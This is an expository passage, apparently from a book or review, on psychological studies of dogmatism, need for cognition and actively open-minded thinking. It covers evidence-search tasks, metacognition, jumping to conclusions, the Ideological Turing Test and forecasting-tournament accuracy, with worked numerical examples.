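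Dogmatic participants were about as accurate as others in their first answers, and no more confident. Their final answers were slightly less accurate, mainly because they had looked again less often, and they earned less money. So they were not simply better at judging when a second look was worth paying for. How often people looked again was unrelated to whether they were on the political left or right.

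To see how dogmatic people decided, the researchers modelled each choice with a logistic equation:

probability of looking again = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · cost))).

Here β₀ is a person's general readiness to look, β₁ is how much their confidence affects the choice, and β₂ is how much the price does. Both β₁ and β₂ are usually negative. The researchers let each of the three depend on dogmatism. For readiness, for example,

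β₀ for a given person = average β₀ + ρ₀ · dogmatism + individual variation.

The estimate of ρ₀ was negative (95 percent range −.40 to −.07), so dogmatic people were less willing to look for information overall. The corresponding estimate for confidence was positive (.02 to .27). This brings the negative confidence coefficient, β₁, closer to zero, so dogmatic people's choices depended less on how sure they felt. Dogmatism did not change the effect of price.

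The two shifts add up when a person is unsure and nearly cancel when they are sure. The invented example below leaves out the price and sets confidence to −1 for an unsure person and 1 for a sure one. The less dogmatic person has β₀ = 0 and β₁ = −1, and the more dogmatic person has β₀ = −0.5 and β₁ = −0.7.

| Person | Chance of looking again when unsure | Chance of looking again when sure |
|---|---|---|
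| Less dogmatic | 73% | 27% |
| More dogmatic | 55% | 23% |

Schulz and colleagues found this pattern. People are wrong more often when they feel unsure, so dogmatic participants skipped the second look on many of the trials where it would have corrected them. In the weighted updating model's terms, they collected fewer pieces of evidence, but their search doesn't show how much weight they gave to the evidence they had.

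### Is this only a dislike of effort?

A participant might decline the second look because they find the dots tiring, not because they are dogmatic. The design rules out saving time as the motive, since participants who declined saved points but had to sit through the empty boxes. They could still rest their eyes and attention, though, and Schulz and colleagues did not measure need for cognition.

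A rough calculation suggests that need for cognition couldn't explain much of the relation between dogmatism and search. It correlated at only −.14 with dogmatism in Sternberg and colleagues' student sample, so to account for all of the −.12 relation, it would have to correlate with search at about .86. No personality questionnaire predicts behaviour in a task like this nearly that well.

Carelessness is a more serious alternative explanation. Most people score well below the midpoint of the DOG scale, so someone who answers at random will tend to look more dogmatic than average. A careless person might also skip the second look and pay little attention to their own confidence. Dogmatic participants' first answers were as accurate as other participants', but this is weaker evidence against carelessness than it seems, because the researchers had matched the difficulty to each participant beforehand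 so that everyone would be right about equally often. Still, participants who stopped trying after that stage should have become less accurate, and dogmatic people showed no clear drop.

The task also differs from most real disputes because participants knew that the extra information would help. Schulz and colleagues note that relying on a first judgment can be sensible when further information may be unreliable. Ruth would probably buy the second look every time, since she reads far more about taxes than most people do. If dogmatism always meant searching too little, she would hardly count as dogmatic. The study explained only 1 or 2 percent of the variance, so many people like her could be exceptions to its finding.

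### Missing one's own mistakes

Two years earlier, members of the same group had tested how dogmatic people use evidence they can't avoid seeing. In *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018) gave a similar dot task to samples of 381 and 417 American adults. Their measure of dogmatism combined rigid belief with intolerance of political opponents, so it is narrower and more political than Altemeyer's definition.

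In one part of the study, participants judged the dots and rated their confidence, and earned more when their confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers calculated each person's metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. This differs from overconfidence. A person who is always 90 percent sure has no sensitivity, while one who is 95 percent sure when right and 80 percent sure when wrong has some, even if both figures are too high. More dogmatic people had slightly lower sensitivity, with coefficients of −.12 and −.13. They were as accurate as others and no more confident overall, but they were too sure of their wrong answers.

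In another part, participants saw a second set of dots after choosing and then rated their confidence. When the first choice had been wrong, the new dots usually counted against it, so confidence should have fallen. It fell less among dogmatic people, with coefficients of −.15 in the first sample and −.10 in the second. When the first choice had been right, dogmatic people's confidence rose about as much as other people's. As in the later study, the researchers used one-sided tests for the second sample, and its coefficient would not quite be significant by a two-sided test.

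Rollwage and colleagues compared three mathematical models, and the best one gave the new evidence its normal weight and added a bonus to whichever answer the person had already chosen. This suggests that dogmatic people don't discount evidence against them. Suppose the first dots favour the left box by odds of 2 to 1, so a participant chooses left. The table shows what happens if the participant then doubles the odds of their own choice.

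| New dots | Correct confidence in "left" | Confidence with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Favour left by 4 to 1 | 89% | 94% |
| Favour right by 4 to 1 | 33% | 50% |

The bonus is the same in both rows, but it adds 17 percentage points after contrary evidence and only 5 after supporting evidence, because there is little room for confidence to rise further. A constant bonus can therefore look like a bias against contrary evidence. The distinction would matter in practice, because someone with a fixed bonus will change their mind once the evidence is strong enough, whereas someone who discounts contrary evidence may never accept any of it. The mechanism is less certain than the slower loss of confidence, though, because the best model had only a modest advantage over the next best and predicted a mixture of dogmatism and authoritarianism.

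These experiments test dogmatism more directly than any questionnaire because they compare people's confidence with their accuracy. They also show that part of dogmatism may have nothing to do with protecting cherished opinions, since people have no such opinions about the dots they were asked to judge. But the same laboratory produced both sets of results, using similar tasks and online samples, so they support each other less than results from separate groups would.

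### Deciding early and failing to revise

Clinical psychologists have developed other tasks to study delusions. In one, the experimenter draws coloured beads from one of two jars, and the participant says when they know which jar the beads are coming from. Psychologists call it "jumping to conclusions" when a participant decides after one or two beads.

Pytlik, Soll and Mehl (2020), in *Thinking Preferences and Conspiracy Belief*, used a version of the task with fish. One pond holds 60 orange fish and 40 blue, and the other has the proportions reversed. After one orange fish, the chance that it came from the mostly orange pond is 60 percent. After two, it is 69 percent. After the full sequence of ten, with eight orange fish and two blue, it is about 92 percent, so waiting gave participants much stronger evidence.

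In a study by Pytlik and colleagues, 69 of 488 participants decided after seeing one or two fish. These 69 scored about half a standard deviation lower on need for cognition than the others. Across the sample, need for cognition correlated at .15 with the number of fish people saw before deciding. People who jumped to conclusions also believed in more conspiracy theories. The researchers did not measure dogmatism or actively open-minded thinking.

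Deciding early saves time in the fish task, whereas the empty boxes in the dot experiment did not. Tom might stop at two fish because he wants to finish, even though he knows he could be wrong. The correlation of .15 is also far below the .86 required for need for cognition to explain why dogmatic people looked at the dots less often. Early decisions lead to more mistakes, but the task ends when the person decides, so it can't show whether they would have changed their mind.

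Todd Woodward, Steffen Moritz and colleagues introduced a task in 2006 that measures revision. Participants read a short story one sentence at a time and rate several explanations after each sentence. For example, the first sentence might say that Anna is running out of a shop, and a reader may think she has stolen something. The next sentences say that she is holding a stranger's wallet and shouting at a man ahead of her, which makes it more likely that he dropped it. People who still rate theft as likely show a bias against disconfirming evidence. This bias is closer to dogmatism than the number of fish is, but the researchers designed the task to study delusions in schizophrenia, not need for cognition or dogmatism in the general population. Participants also have no stake in Anna's honesty, so the task, like the dot tasks, measures how people revise impressions rather than convictions.

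### Arguing for the other side

The Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, uses people's convictions. It challenges them to state an opponent's case so well that opponents can't tell them from one of their own. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned it into an experiment in *The Ideological Turing Test* and presented it as a behavioural measure of open-mindedness, partly because few people will admit in a questionnaire to being closed-minded.

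The researchers recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of the disputes over veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the other side passed the relative test if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons written by their own members. It passed the absolute test if they agreed or strongly agreed with it.

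| Writers | Passed relative test | Passed absolute test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| For vaccines | 54% | 49% |
| Against vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Leave voters | 64% | 46% |
| Remain voters | 66% | 44% |

Most people could evidently say what their opponents think. The low figure for vegans on the absolute test had more to do with the raters than with what the vegans wrote. Non-vegans were lukewarm about all arguments for eating animals, and rated even those from other non-vegans at 4.5, close to neutral. This also made the relative test much easier for vegans than for people writing for raters with firm views, so the rates for different topics aren't really comparable.

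People who passed had a better opinion of their opponents, but usually only slightly. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the claim that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed. On veganism, 70 percent of those who passed the absolute test rejected the claim that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed. For the relative test, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. The gap on the absolute test is probably large because vegans failed that test more often and may also have been more inclined to think their opponents immoral.

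Brand and colleagues did not give participants a questionnaire on need for cognition, dogmatism or actively open-minded thinking, so we cannot tell from this study whether any of these traits predicts success. People who spent more time reading about the topic, or discussing it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, and on the absolute test of veganism they were less likely to. This gives some reason to doubt that need for cognition would help, even though people who enjoy thinking about a dispute might be expected to learn what both sides say.

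The experiment also didn't require anyone to change their mind. Ruth could probably write an excellent case against tax cuts, because she has spent years finding fault with such cases. People need to know an opposing argument to weigh it fairly, and the test measures that knowledge well, but someone can pass it and remain as dogmatic as before.

### Who gives more accurate answers

People who enjoy thinking are slightly more accurate on reasoning problems. Mækelæ and colleagues also gave participants puzzles about logic, base rates and probability, and the number they solved correlated at .18 with need for cognition. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for performance on the n-back. Extra thought helps with these puzzles because they contain all the information needed to solve them.

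In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) reported three studies in which people estimated or predicted uncertain quantities. The studies varied how much control participants had over the amount of information they collected beforehand. The researchers measured four traits that might make people persist in collecting information: actively open-minded thinking, need for cognition, grit, and the tendency to hold out for the best option instead of accepting one that is good enough.

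Only open-minded thinking predicted how well people did. Open-minded people collected more information, and people who collected more did better. Consistent with this, Schulz and colleagues later found that dogmatic people searched less and were therefore less accurate. The agreement is reassuring because the studies used quite different tasks and questionnaires.

The null result for need for cognition is more surprising, since high scorers waited for more fish in Pytlik and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking like to work on the information they already have. For example, someone given three facts about a company might build an elaborate theory of its prospects instead of asking for a fourth. Haran and colleagues may also have missed a small effect, since reliably detecting a correlation of .15 takes several hundred participants.

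### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting world events is a harder test, because nobody knows the answers yet and many people hold strong views. Between 2011 and 2015, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as a leader losing office by a given date. Volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until each question closed.

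The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. For example, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

In 2015 Mellers and colleagues reported on 743 people who had made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Actively open-minded thinking correlated with accuracy at only about .10, which accounts for 1 percent of the variance. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated more strongly, at .23. How often people revised their forecasts had the strongest correlation, at .49, which accounts for 24 percent of the variance.

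So how people revised their beliefs predicted accuracy much better than what they said about changing them. Some of this advantage comes from the scoring, because organizers averaged each person's score over the days a question was open, and the answer tends to become clearer as news arrives. Suppose two people both start at 60 percent on an event that later happens. One never returns to the question and scores 0.16. The other moves to 90 percent halfway through and averages 0.085, although their first guesses were equally good. Frequent revision also reflects how much time a person spends on the tournament, which could depend on interest or free time as much as on an open mind.

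Pavel Atanasov, Mellers and colleagues examined revision more closely in 2020, using more than 400,000 forecasts from all four years. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. The least accurate tended either to confirm their first forecast when they returned to it or to make rare, large changes. People who revised often scored higher on open-mindedness and looked at more information. People who revised in small steps scored higher on tests of reasoning, and their advantage came mainly from better first forecasts.

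Small steps can be appropriate rather than a sign of conservatism, the tendency to move too little, because most days bring only weak evidence about whether a government will fall. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move someone from 60 percent to only 64. A forecaster who applies ten such pieces of evidence as they arrive will end up at about 90 percent, while someone who ignores each one as too slight to matter will still be at 60 percent, without ever having rejected a strong argument.

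The evidence on need for cognition is less direct. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the tournament's best performers as people who score high on it. But these forecasters also did unusually well on intelligence tests and knew more about politics, so we can't tell from comparing them with ordinary forecasters how much their enjoyment of thinking contributed. It may have helped mainly by bringing them back to the same questions week after week. Ruth would enjoy the research as much as any of them, but her accuracy on questions about taxes would depend on whether she changed her forecast when the figures came in.
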